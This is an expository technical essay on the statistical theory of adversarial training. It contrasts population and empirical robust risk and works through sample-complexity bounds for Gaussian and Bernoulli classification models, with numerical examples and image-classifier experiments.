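# Population and Empirical Robust Risk in the Theory of Adversarial Training, and What Simplified Models Show about Practice

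## Robust risk on the distribution and on the training set

Adversarial training is a way of fitting a machine-learning model so that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input do not change the output. It is a response to adversarial examples, which are inputs, typically photographs, altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but an otherwise accurate classifier labels them wrongly. Adversarial training fits the model to the most damaging version of each training input that an adversary could produce within a fixed limit, whereas ordinary training uses the inputs as they are. Researchers developed it mainly on image classifiers and have since applied it to language models.

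Much of the theory concerns the average worst-case error over the whole data distribution. Practitioners minimise the average worst-case error over a finite training set. The two averages can differ greatly, and a theorem about one may not hold for the other.

### The min-max problem

Most later work uses the formulation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Take a distribution $\mathcal D$ over pairs of an input $x\in\mathbb R^d$ and a label $y$, a model $f$, and a loss $\ell$ that is large when the output of $f$ fits the label badly. The adversary may add to $x$ any perturbation $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$. The number $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and the choice of norm matters as much as the number: under the $\ell_\infty$ norm every coordinate (every pixel, say) may move by up to $\varepsilon$,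 while under the $\ell_2$ norm the whole perturbation may have Euclidean length at most $\varepsilon$. Adversarial training aims at

$$\min_f R_\varepsilon(f),\qquad R_\varepsilon(f)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack on a given model, and the outer minimisation is the training. Mądry and colleagues trace this min-max form back to the statistician Abraham Wald.

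$R_\varepsilon(f)$ is the population robust risk. Nobody can compute it for real images, because nobody knows $\mathcal D$. What a training run minimises is the empirical robust risk on a sample $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$,

$$\widehat R_\varepsilon(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f(x_i+\delta),y_i\big),$$

and the robust generalisation gap is the difference between the two for the same model, which *Does Order Matter* (2026) writes as

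$$\mathrm{Gap}_\varepsilon(f)=R_\varepsilon(f)-\widehat R_\varepsilon(f).$$

For a model fixed before the sample is drawn, this gap is zero on average. It becomes positive because training fits $f$ to the sample.

The gap between robust risk on the training set and on the distribution can be very large. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) adversarially trained convolutional networks on two standard image datasets. On MNIST, which consists of handwritten digits, the network reached around 90% accuracy under attack, with similar training and test figures. On CIFAR-10, which consists of small colour photographs in ten classes, the network fitted the training set completely even under attack, but its accuracy on attacked test images was only 47%, about 50 points lower.

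Work on language models often overlooks the distinction between population and empirical robust risk. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) describes both risks and argues that researchers have concentrated on the inner maximisation, while current methods do not address the gap between the two. That claim would be too strong for image classifiers. Wang, Liu and Gao (2024), in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, point to several methods for countering robust overfitting, where robust test error rises while robust training error still falls.

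### Differences that are not the gap

**Standard error and robust error.** Standard error is the share of fresh inputs that a classifier gets wrong with no adversary present, and robust error is the share for which some allowed perturbation produces a mistake. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call the difference the boundary error, which is the probability that an input is classified correctly but lies within $\varepsilon$ of the decision boundary. Both errors are averages over the distribution, so their definitions don't involve a training set. The CIFAR-10 network of Schmidt and colleagues had a standard test accuracy of about 87%, which puts its boundary error near 40 points and its robust generalisation gap near 50. For a model class of fixed capacity, enough data would close the generalisation gap but might leave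 much of the boundary error.

Zhang and colleagues construct an example in which more data would not help. Inputs are uniform on $[0,1]$ and the correct label flips every $\varepsilon$. The classifier that follows the labels exactly has standard error 0 and robust error 1, while a classifier that always answers "positive" has standard and robust error 1/2. One may fairly object that the adversary in this example moves inputs to places where the true label is different. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) make this objection more generally in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, arguing that the usual definition treats the label as constant throughout the ball around $x$ and so penalises a classifier for following a real change in the label. Their alternative counts only perturbations that do not change the label given by a reference classifier, such as a human viewer. The usual definition has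 remained standard, and the formulas below use it.

For a deep network, the inner maximisation has no known formula, so researchers usually approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a point near $x$ and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction given by the sign of the loss gradient. Whenever a step leaves the permitted region, PGD moves back to the nearest point inside it. The point reached after a set number of steps is used in place of the true worst case.

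The loss of a deep network is not concave in the input, so PGD can stop at a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good evidence about attacks that use gradients, but, as they acknowledge, it does not rule out isolated points with much higher loss. A longer search sometimes finds more adversarial examples. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019), one CIFAR-10 model has 57.4% accuracy under the strongest attack in the main comparison and 52.9% under PGD with 1,000 restarts, though the second figure comes from a tenth of the test set.

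An attack can fail to find errors that exist, but every error it finds is real, so the robust error measured on a training or test set is a lower bound on the true robust error on that set. The measured generalisation gap is the difference between two such lower bounds, so it can be larger or smaller than the true gap.

**Training loss and errors.** The aim is to minimise the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. This is computationally intractable in general, even without an adversary, so training uses a smooth surrogate. A common one for labels $y=\pm1$ is the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ is the model's score times $y$ and is positive when the classification is right. The two losses can rank classifiers differently. Suppose one classifier has worst-case margins of 0.1 and 0.1 on two inputs, and another has 5 and −0.1. The first makes no mistakes but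 has an average logistic loss of 0.64, compared with 0.38 for the second, which gets one of the two inputs wrong.

Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound on robust error in terms of a surrogate loss, which gives a principled link between the two. However, they work only with population risks and leave finite samples to later research. The gap in loss and the gap in error are both legitimate quantities, but the size of one does not give the size of the other.

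### Where the excess risk of a trained model comes from

Let $R^*_\varepsilon$ be the lowest population robust risk that any classifier whatever can achieve. Training searches a restricted class, for instance all linear classifiers or all settings of one network's weights. Write $f_{\mathcal F}$ for the member of the class with the lowest population risk, $\bar f$ for the member with the lowest empirical risk, and $\hat f$ for the model that the training run actually returns. Then

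$$R_\varepsilon(\hat f)-R^*_\varepsilon=\underbrace{R_\varepsilon(f_{\mathcal F})-R^*_\varepsilon}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{R_\varepsilon(\bar f)-R_\varepsilon(f_{\mathcal F})}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{R_\varepsilon(\hat f)-R_\varepsilon(\bar f)}_{\text{optimisation}}.$$

Approximation error arises from restricting the class of predictors, and estimation error from choosing among them using a sample. Optimisation error arises because a training run does not find the exact minimiser. In this form the optimisation term can be negative, because $\bar f$ is best on the sample and a run that stops short of it may do better on fresh data.

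In expectation, the generalisation gap bounds the estimation error, although the gap itself does not appear in the formula. Wang and colleagues take the excess risk of $\hat f$ over the best model in the class and add and subtract empirical risks. This splits the excess into four terms: the generalisation gap of $\hat f$, an optimisation term measured on the training set (which, unlike the one above, cannot be negative), a term that is never positive, and a term whose average over samples is zero. Applied to $\bar f$, the same steps show that the expected estimation error is at most the expected gap of $\bar f$. A large gap does not imply a large estimation error, however. If the best model in the class has a robust error of 40% and a flexible learner fits its sample perfectly while also reaching 40% on fresh inputs, the gap is 40 points and the estimation error is zero.

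A population analysis assumes infinitely many examples, so the empirical and population risks coincide, $\bar f$ becomes $f_{\mathcal F}$, and the gap and the estimation error are both zero. Such analyses usually also study the exact minimiser, which removes the optimisation error and leaves only the approximation error. Exact minimisation is a separate assumption that no amount of data would justify.

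*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) makes both assumptions explicitly in a theorem where the sample counts go to infinity and the model is any minimiser of the population risk. The theorem shows that, outside one special case, every positive budget leaves the standard error a constant amount above its optimum. Scarce data cannot explain this increase in error, but the theorem does not show how large the increase is compared with the error that scarce data would add. The simplification can be a sensible choice. *Taming the Long Tail* (2026), which studies training sets in which some classes are rare, uses population risk to isolate the effect of the imbalance and to motivate a training method, and acknowledges that a gap to the empirical risk exists in practice.

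### Linear classifiers and the dual norm

Theorists return to linear models because there the inner maximisation has an exact solution. A linear classifier outputs the sign of $w^\top x$ for a weight vector $w$, and its margin on an example is $y\,w^\top x$. A perturbation changes that margin to

$$y\,w^\top(x+\delta)=y\,w^\top x+y\,w^\top\delta .$$

Only the last term depends on $\delta$. The set of allowed perturbations is symmetric, so the factor $y=\pm1$ makes no difference to how low that term can go, and its minimum is $-\varepsilon\max_{\|u\|\le1}w^\top u$. The maximum in this expression is by definition the dual norm of $w$, written $\|w\|_*$. Hence

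$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}y\,w^\top(x+\delta)=y\,w^\top x-\varepsilon\|w\|_* .$$

For a linear classifier with weights $w$, the worst perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ lowers every margin by the same amount, $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual of the norm used to measure the perturbation. If that norm is $\ell_\infty$, the dual norm is $\|w\|_1$, the sum of the absolute weights, and the worst perturbation of an input with label $y \in \{-1, 1\}$ is $-\varepsilon\,y\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. The $\ell_2$ norm is its own dual, and the worst perturbation is $-\varepsilon\,y\,w/\|w\|_2$.

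Any loss that decreases in the margin, such as the logistic loss, is largest where the margin is smallest, so the min-max problem reduces to an ordinary minimisation with $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ subtracted from each margin. This removes the attack error discussed above but not the generalisation gap. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (2025) reports simulations of logistic regression with the exact $\ell_2$ attack, on ten communicating nodes with ten examples each. The robust generalisation gap grew with $\varepsilon$ and with the number of training steps.

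Robust error has a closed form too once the data are Gaussian. In the Gaussian model the label is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input is normal with mean $y\theta$ and covariance $\sigma^2I$. The product $yx$ then has mean $\theta$ for both classes, so the margin $y\,w^\top x$ is normal with mean $w^\top\theta$ and standard deviation $\sigma\|w\|_2$. By the dual-norm identity, the adversary succeeds when this margin falls below $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, which happens with probability

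$$\mathrm{err}_\varepsilon(w)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\|w\|_*-w^\top\theta}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right).$$

Carmon and colleagues give this expression for $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Here:

- $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$.
- $\theta$ is the mean of the positive class, and $-\theta$ that of the negative class.
- $w^\top\theta$ is the average margin, which measures how well the weights line up with the true direction between the classes.
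- $\sigma$ is the noise in each coordinate, and $\sigma\|w\|_2$ is the resulting spread of the margin.
- $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ is what the adversary takes off the margin. Setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives the standard error.

Multiplying $w$ by a positive constant changes nothing, so only its direction counts.

A numerical case shows how the quantities of this section come apart. Let $d=100$, let every coordinate of $\theta$ equal 1, and let $\sigma=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The best linear classifier for both errors is $w=\theta$, with a standard error of $\Phi(-2)$, or 2.3%, and a robust error of $\Phi(-1)$, or 15.9%. (With the same number as an $\ell_2$ budget, the robust error would be only 2.9%.)

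Now suppose $\theta$ is unknown and a learner uses $\hat w=\frac1n\sum_i y_ix_i$, the average over $n=25$ examples. Each coordinate of $\hat w$ is 1 plus noise of standard deviation 1. The average margin stays near 100, but $\|\hat w\|_2$ grows from 10 to about 14 and $\|\hat w\|_1$ from 100 to about 117. On fresh inputs, the standard error is about 8% and the robust error about 28%. On the 25 training inputs, the robust error is roughly 2%, because each input contributed to $\hat w$ and so raised its own margin. The robust generalisation gap is about 26 points, the difference between standard and robust error on fresh inputs is about 20 points, and the excess robust error over the best linear classifier is about 12 points.

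The formula for $\mathrm{err}_\varepsilon(w)$ is exact for any fixed $w$, including one learned from data, provided that the test inputs are drawn independently of the training data. Finite data affect this risk only through $w$, so a conclusion drawn from the formula at the ideal $w$ may not hold for a learned one. In the Gaussian model, one can often determine mathematically whether it does. For example, Schmidt and colleagues prove that robust learning in this model can require far more examples than standard learning.

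The other question is whether the conclusion holds for deep networks. The derivation required a score that is linear in the input, so that one perturbation, up to the sign of $y$, was the worst for every example. It also required a normally distributed margin. Neither condition holds for a deep network, and for photographs there is no known $\theta$ to put into the formula. Answering the question requires training networks and measuring their errors under attack.

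## Two Gaussian classes: how many samples robustness needs

Schmidt and colleagues used the Gaussian model to work out how many extra training examples a learner needs when an adversary may perturb the test inputs. They set the parameters so that one example is enough for ordinary classification, which means any further examples are needed only for robustness. They prove that the number of extra examples grows roughly as the square root of the dimension.

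In their setting the mean vector $\theta$ has length $\sqrt d$, so a typical coordinate has size 1. The noise $\sigma$ in each coordinate is of order $d^{1/4}$, far larger than the signal when $d$ is large. The adversary may move every coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$, a constant below 1. For large $d$, the weights $w=\theta$ have almost no standard or robust error, so the only difficulty is estimating $\theta$ from limited data.

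### What noise in the weights costs

The learner uses the same label-weighted mean as in the numerical case of the previous section, which equals $\theta$ plus noise:

$$\hat w=\theta+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\,g,$$

where $g$ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. The formula for $\mathrm{err}_\varepsilon(w)$ in the previous section compares three quantities: the average margin $\hat w^\top\theta$, its spread $\sigma\|\hat w\|_2$, and the amount $\varepsilon\|\hat w\|_1$ that the adversary takes off.

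Even with one training example, the average margin is about $d$, because the noise in different coordinates has random signs and mostly cancels. The margin's standard deviation is about $\sigma^2\sqrt d$, so the average is about $\sqrt d/\sigma^2$ standard deviations above zero. Setting $\sigma=c\,d^{1/4}$ makes this ratio $1/c^2$ in every dimension, which is why the noise is scaled that way. Schmidt and colleagues prove that if $c$ is below a certain constant, one example gives a standard error of at most 1% with high probability. A conference reviewer of their paper pointed out that this result depends on the two class means being exact opposites, so that an example of one class also locates the other.

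In $\|\hat w\|_1$ nothing cancels, because it is a sum of absolute values. When noise dominates the weights, each coordinate contributes about $0.8\,\sigma/\sqrt n$ (the mean absolute value of a normal variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.8$ times its standard deviation). The adversary takes off about $0.8\,\varepsilon\sigma d/\sqrt n$ in total, which exceeds the average margin $d$ whenever

$$n<\frac2\pi\,\varepsilon^2\sigma^2 .$$

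When $\sigma$ is proportional to $d^{1/4}$, the right-hand side is proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$. This argument is heuristic and covers only one estimator, but its result has the same form as the theorem.

In this example, $d=10{,}000$, every coordinate of $\theta$ is 1, $\sigma=4$, and $\varepsilon=0.35$. The average margin is about 10,000 in every row of the table.

| Weights | Taken off by the adversary | Spread of the margin | Robust test error |
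|---|---|---|---|
| $\hat w$, $n=1$ | 11,518 | 1,649 | 82% |
| $\hat w$, $n=2$ | 8,387 | 1,200 | 9% |
| $\hat w$, $n=3$ | 7,045 | 1,007 | 0.2% |
| $\hat w$, $n=4$ | 6,269 | 894 | 0.002% |
| $w=\theta$ | 3,500 | 400 | practically 0 |

For $n=1$, each coordinate of $\hat w$ is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 4, so its mean absolute value is 3.29. This makes $\|\hat w\|_1$ about 32,900, and 0.35 times that is 11,518. The length $\|\hat w\|_2$ is $\sqrt{10{,}000\times17}$, or 412. The robust error is $\Phi(1{,}518/1{,}649)=\Phi(0.92)$, or 82%, and it varies by about six percentage points from one draw of the training example to another. The standard error is $\Phi(-6.1)$, less than one in a hundred million.

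A classifier that always gives the same answer has a robust error of 50%, so the one-example classifier does worse than a learner that ignores its data. This failure can't be detected from the training set. The margin on the single training input is $\|x\|_2^2$, about 170,000, and the adversary can reduce it by only 11,518, so the robust training error is zero. The robust generalisation gap is therefore 82 points.

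Two or three more examples close the gap here, but the number needed depends on the dimension. With the same ratio $\sigma=0.4\,d^{1/4}$, the same $\varepsilon$, and $d=10^8$, one example still gives a negligible standard error, while the robust error falls below one half only at about 135 examples.

### The two bounds

Schmidt and colleagues prove that the label-weighted mean of $64\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples has robust error of at most 1% with high probability if $\sigma\le d^{1/4}/32$ and $\varepsilon\le1/4$. One example is enough when $\varepsilon<\frac14d^{-1/4}$.

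Their lower bound holds for every learning algorithm, with any kind of classifier and any amount of computation. If $\theta$ has a standard normal distribution and

$$n\le\frac{\varepsilon^2\sigma^2}{8\log d},$$

the expected robust error is at least $\frac12(1-\frac1d)$. With $\sigma$ of order $d^{1/4}$, this rules out learning from fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, up to a constant.

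The lower bound on the number of samples needed for robustness also applies at a robust error of 1%, since a learner that cannot get below 50% with $n$ examples cannot reach 1% with them either. A single example is enough for a standard error of 1%, so the gap remains when the two are compared at equal error. This answers a reviewer's objection that the upper bound is for an error of 1% and the lower bound for an error near 50%.

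The lower bound grows with $d$ and $\varepsilon$ at the same rate as the upper bound, apart from a logarithm, and in that sense it is nearly tight, as Schmidt and colleagues say. The constants, however, are far apart. With $\sigma=d^{1/4}/32$, the lower bound is $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/(8192\log d)$, and the upper bound is larger by a factor of about $500{,}000\log d$. The theorems therefore describe how the number of samples needed for robustness grows, but are of little use for predicting the number itself.

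The upper bound does not cover the worked example, because $\sigma$ is 4 and the bound's limit, $d^{1/4}/32$, is 0.31. A more general bound in the appendix does apply and guarantees at most 1% robust error with 66 examples, although three are enough. The lower bound rules out only $n\le0.03$, so it excludes no training set with at least one example.

### Why no algorithm can do better

The proof of the lower bound is short, and the adversary in it is surprisingly weak.

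1. Let $\theta$ be random, with a standard normal distribution in each coordinate. Its length is then close to $\sqrt d$. If an algorithm has a high robust error on average over these vectors, there must be at least one $\theta$ for which its error is that high.

2. Now hold the training set fixed. Each $z_i=y_ix_i$ is a noisy copy of $\theta$, and $\bar z$ is their average. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of $\theta$ given the training set (its posterior) is normal, with mean
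$$\mu'=\frac{n}{n+\sigma^2}\,\bar z$$
and variance $\sigma^2/(n+\sigma^2)$ in each coordinate. When $n$ is much smaller than $\sigma^2$, the posterior mean is close to zero because the data say little about any single coordinate.

3. A fresh positive input is $\theta$ plus noise. Given the training set, it is normal with mean $\mu'$ and variance $\sigma^2+\sigma^2/(n+\sigma^2)$ in each coordinate. A fresh negative input has mean $-\mu'$ and the same variance.

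4. Suppose that no coordinate of $\mu'$ is larger than $\varepsilon$ in absolute value. The adversary can then subtract $\mu'$ from every positive input and add it to every negative one. Both classes now have the same distribution, centred on zero. Any classifier calls some share $p$ of that distribution positive, so it is wrong on a share $1-p$ of the positives and $p$ of the negatives. The average is exactly one half.

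5. It remains to find how often $\mu'$ is small enough. Over random training sets, $\mu'$ has the same distribution as $\sqrt{n/(n+\sigma^2)}\,v$, where $v$ is a standard normal vector. The expected robust error is therefore at least
$$\frac12\,\mathbb P\left[\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+\sigma^2}}\;\|v\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\right].$$
With probability at least $1-1/d$, no coordinate of $v$ exceeds $2\sqrt{2\log d}$ in absolute value. Substituting this gives the condition on $n$ stated above.

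The adversary computes $\mu'$ from the training data alone, without knowing $\theta$, seeing the classifier or adapting to the individual input. One perturbation per class works against every classifier trained on those data. Schmidt and colleagues connect this with the observation that adversarial examples made for one neural network often fool another. The same argument covers a milder threat, in which the class means shift by up to $\varepsilon$ per coordinate between training and use but nobody alters individual inputs.

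### Binary data and thresholding

How many extra samples robustness needs depends on the distribution. Schmidt and colleagues show this with a second model, the Bernoulli model, in which robustness needs no extra samples. Here $\theta$ is a vector of $+1$s and $-1$s, and so is every input. Coordinate $i$ of an input with label $y$ equals $y\theta_i$ with probability $\frac12+\tau$ and $-y\theta_i$ otherwise. With $\tau$ of order $d^{-1/4}$, one example is again enough for a standard error of 1%.

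A linear classifier again needs many more examples to be robust. For budgets below $3\tau$, Schmidt and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $\varepsilon^2d/\log d$. The budgets here are at most of order $d^{-1/4}$, so the bound comes to about $\sqrt d/\log d$, as in the Gaussian case. For budgets above $3\tau$, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 1/6, however much data it is trained on.

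A small change to the classifier removes the problem: it replaces each coordinate by its sign before classifying. Since the original coordinates are $\pm1$, no perturbation below 1 can change a sign, so this step restores the original input exactly. The robust error then equals the standard error, and one training example is enough for both.

For instance, let $d=10{,}000$ and $\tau=0.1$. The linear classifier learned from one example has an average margin of about 400 with a standard deviation of about 98, so it rarely misclassifies unperturbed inputs. An adversary with $\varepsilon=0.06$ reduces the margin by 600 and causes errors on about 98% of inputs. If the inputs are thresholded first, perturbations with $\varepsilon<1$ have no effect on a classifier with the same weights.

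One reviewer called the thresholding result "a bit trivial", and mathematically it is. The restoring step works for every distribution on $\pm1$ vectors, and independence is needed only for the claims about one example and about linear classifiers. Another reviewer doubted that the model explains the robustness of networks on MNIST, because it treats pixels as independent given the class, and the pixels of digits are not. This objection matters less than it seems to, because the restoring step depends on how close pixels are to pure black or white, and most MNIST pixels are close.

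### Experiments on images

Schmidt and colleagues then trained convolutional networks on subsets of the image datasets MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which has more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. Each larger subset contained the smaller ones, and the classes were balanced. They trained with PGD attacks at several budgets, tested with 20-step PGD, and plotted the best accuracy over all training budgets and network sizes.

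On all three datasets, reaching a given test accuracy took considerably more training examples with an attack than without. SVHN is the most informative because it is large enough for the accuracy curves to level off, and standard accuracy reached its maximum with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. On CIFAR-10 the curves did not level off. Even with the full dataset, robust test accuracy was 47%, and the large generalisation gap described in the previous section remained.

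The experiments support the claim that robustness takes more data. They do not test the $\sqrt d$ rate, because they vary the number of images but not the number of pixels. They also cannot show whether the limit applies to all algorithms or only to the networks used. The 47% was the best published figure at the time, and later networks have far exceeded it. A leaderboard that Carlini copied into *Initial Query* has a 2023 entry at 71.07%, from a network trained with an additional 50 million synthetic images. The improvement is consistent with a data shortage, although the architecture changed too.

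Thresholding gives a more specific test of the theory. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of the MNIST network with two fixed filters, $\max(0,x-\varepsilon)$ and $\max(0,x-(1-\varepsilon))$, applied to each pixel $x$ between 0 and 1. The first filter outputs zero for a black pixel however an adversary with budget $\varepsilon$ perturbs it. With the fixed layer, the network needed significantly fewer images to become robust, and at $\varepsilon=0.1$ it came close to the best published robustness with no other change to the architecture or the training. The original network could have learned such filters, so the fixed layer added no capacity and only removed the need to learn them from limited data.

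On CIFAR-10, where pixels take intermediate values, the same filters made no significant difference. The Bernoulli model predicts a benefit only for nearly binary images, so it implies both the success on MNIST and the failure on CIFAR-10. The failure of pixel rounding on colour photographs, which a reviewer had cited as evidence against the model, is therefore consistent with it.

### Do harder distributions inherit the bound?

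Schmidt and colleagues claim that more complicated setups inherit the Gaussian model's hardness if they can "simulate" it. This doesn't imply that photographs need at least as many examples as two Gaussian classes merely because photographs are more complicated. The paper doesn't define "simulate", so it is unclear which setups the claim covers.

To prove that another family of distributions inherits the Gaussian lower bound, one would use a reduction. Suppose that some learner needs few examples from the new family. To use it on Gaussian data, one has to convert Gaussian examples into examples from the new family without knowing $\theta$, run the learner on them, and apply the resulting classifier to converted Gaussian inputs. The conversion must also map any two Gaussian inputs within $\varepsilon$ of each other to points within the perturbation budget that the new learner can handle. If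 such a conversion exists, a learner that needs so few examples would contradict the Gaussian lower bound.

Anyone can generate pure noise, so adding a thousand coordinates of it to the Gaussian model passes this test. Adding one coordinate equal to $10y$ fails, because generating that coordinate for a test input requires knowing the label. The new distribution includes everything in the old one, yet a learner can classify robustly from the extra coordinate alone for any $\varepsilon$ below 10, so a more complex distribution does not necessarily require more samples.

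The reduction fails more subtly for the Bernoulli model. If the entries of $\theta$ are $\pm1$, taking the sign of every coordinate of a Gaussian example gives exactly a Bernoulli example, with $\tau=\Phi(1/\sigma)-\frac12$. But taking signs can turn a small perturbation into a large one. In the worked example, about 7% of the coordinates of a Gaussian input lie within 0.35 of zero, where the adversary can flip the sign. A flip changes the Bernoulli coordinate by 2, which is more than thresholding can correct. The reduction has to fail somewhere, because robustness in the Bernoulli model requires no extra samples when nonlinear classifiers are allowed.

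Nobody has given a reduction of this kind from the Gaussian model to photographs. Schmidt and colleagues list ways in which real images might escape the bound. The noise may be much smaller relative to the signal, or an algorithm may work well for the values of $\theta$ that occur in practice and badly for the rest, since the bound averages over all directions of $\theta$. Such prior knowledge can greatly reduce the error. In the worked example, a learner that knows that the entries of $\theta$ are either all $+1$ or all $-1$ can decide between them from the sum of the coordinates of $yx$. One training example is enough, and the robust error is practically zero instead of 82%.

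The lower bound makes it plausible that robust accuracy on images is weak because of a shortage of data, but the subsampling curves are better evidence for this than the theorem. The lower bound also helped motivate work on using unlabelled data in place of labelled examples, and later papers have cited it in support of new training methods.

### Sharper rates

Schmidt and colleagues bound the number of samples at which learning starts to work. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, found how fast the remaining excess error then falls, for any norm, covariance and $\theta$.

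Their central quantity is a signal-to-noise ratio that takes the adversary into account. For noise of covariance $\sigma^2I$ it is

$$r=\frac{2\,\|\theta-z\|_2}{\sigma},$$

where $z$ is the point closest to $\theta$ among all perturbations within the budget. The adversary uses $z$ to push the two class means towards each other, and the learner is left with an ordinary classification problem in which the means are $\pm(\theta-z)$. The lowest possible robust error is $\Phi(-r/2)$, and the best weights are $\theta-z$. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, this means moving every coordinate of $\theta$ towards zero by $\varepsilon$, and setting to zero those smaller than $\varepsilon$.

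The ordinary signal-to-noise ratio can be a very poor guide to robust error. Dan and colleagues compare two mean vectors of length 6, with $\sigma=1$ and $\varepsilon=6/\sqrt d$. One has every coordinate equal to $6/\sqrt d$, and the other has a single nonzero coordinate of 6. Without an attack, the lowest achievable error is the same for both. Under attack, the adversary can cancel the first vector completely, so every classifier has a robust error of at least 50%, while the best robust error for the second is practically zero in high dimensions.

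The label-weighted mean is not always a good estimator, because it converges to $\theta$, whereas the best weights are $\theta-z$. In the all-ones example the two point in the same direction, so the difference does no harm. Dan and colleagues simulated a case with $d=50$, $\varepsilon=0.1$, one large coordinate and 49 coordinates equal to $\varepsilon$, and the error of the mean levelled off above the optimum. When the large coordinate is 1.1, the formula gives the mean an error of 19.9% with unlimited data, against an optimum of 15.9%. Their own estimator computes the sample mean and covariance, finds the corresponding $z$ and subtracts it. Its excess error goes to zero as the sample grows.

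For the best estimator, the excess robust error is of order

$$e^{-r^2/8}\,\frac dn,$$

up to lower-order terms in the exponent. The lower bound needs no random $\theta$: Dan and colleagues show that the robust problem is at least as hard as the ordinary problem with the closer means, for which a rate was already known. The ordinary excess error has the same form with $2\|\theta\|_2/\sigma$ in place of $r$, so the cost of the adversary is in the exponential factor. For an $\ell_2$ budget of 1, $\sigma=1$ and a mean vector of length 5, that factor is $e^{4.5}$, and robustness takes about 90 times as many examples for the same excess.

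The factor $d/n$ is consistent with the $\sqrt d$ of Schmidt and colleagues because the two results describe different stages of learning. The rate of Dan and colleagues holds as $n$ grows without limit. In the worked example, $r$ is 32.5 and $e^{-r^2/8}$ is about $e^{-132}$, so the excess is negligible long before the rate applies. The rate therefore cannot be used to determine whether the learner needs one example or four.

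For small samples, *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) is more informative. It finds the exact optimal error for every $n$, and the learner that attains it, in a generalised form of the problem with random $\theta$. Applying the optimal-weights rule to the posterior from the proof above shows that, for $d=10{,}000$, $\sigma=4$, $\varepsilon=0.35$ and a standard normal $\theta$, the best learner has a robust error of about 9% after one example, while the label-weighted mean still has 82%. Most of the failure at $n=1$ therefore comes from using the label-weighted mean, and a learner that discards its least certain coordinates avoids it. The $\sqrt d$ growth in the number of samples needed still limits every learner, up to the logarithm.

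### Separated classes and worst-case distributions

Gaussian classes overlap, but the classes in many real tasks may not. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, assume instead that some linear classifier has zero robust error. They note that the gap found by Dan and colleagues depends on the best robust error being much larger than the best standard error, which is impossible when both are zero.

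There is still a gap between robust and standard learning. For any algorithm and any $n$, they construct a separated distribution on which the expected robust error is at least of order $d/n$. On the same distribution, the classifier with the widest margin on the training set has an expected standard error of order $1/n$. The ratio of the two errors is of order $d$, whereas Schmidt and colleagues had found a gap of $\sqrt d$ and left open whether larger gaps were possible.

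In these distributions, the perturbation budget takes up all the space between the classes, so exactly one separating plane is robust. To locate it, the learner needs examples near the edges of the classes, and the number required grows with $d$. Finding a plane that separates the unperturbed classes is easy because many planes do.

When a plane separates the classes with a wide margin even after perturbation, the dimension-dependent gap between standard and robust sample requirements disappears. Bhattacharjee and colleagues analyse an adversarial version of the perceptron. For each example, the algorithm finds the worst perturbation and, if the current weights misclassify the perturbed input, adds that input times its label to the weights. The expected robust error is at most of order $\rho^2/n$, where $\rho$ is the diameter of the perturbed data divided by the distance that remains between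 them and the best plane. The dimension does not appear directly in this bound, but it can enter through $\rho$. In the Gaussian model, leaving aside the rare inputs on the wrong side, distances between inputs are of order $d^{3/4}$ and distances from the plane are of order $\sqrt d$. Then $\rho^2$ is of order $\sqrt d$, so for a fixed error the bound again requires order $\sqrt d$ samples.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues' theorems require that a plane separate the two classes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that real data tend to be well separated, which may be true of photographs, but two classes of images can be far apart without a plane that separates them. A version for kernel methods, which use a plane in a transformed space, relaxes this requirement somewhat, but only for the upper bound.

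The gap also vanishes, for a different reason, when nothing is assumed about the distribution. In *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) prove that for classes of finite VC dimension, the number of examples sufficient for robust learning on every distribution is of the same order as for ordinary learning, whatever the perturbations. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. It is $d+1$ for linear classifiers, so both numbers grow in proportion to $d$. This is consistent with the Gaussian model, where robust learning takes about $\sqrt d$ examples, still fewer than the worst case. The gap exists there because the distribution is so easy without an adversary that ordinary learning takes only one example.

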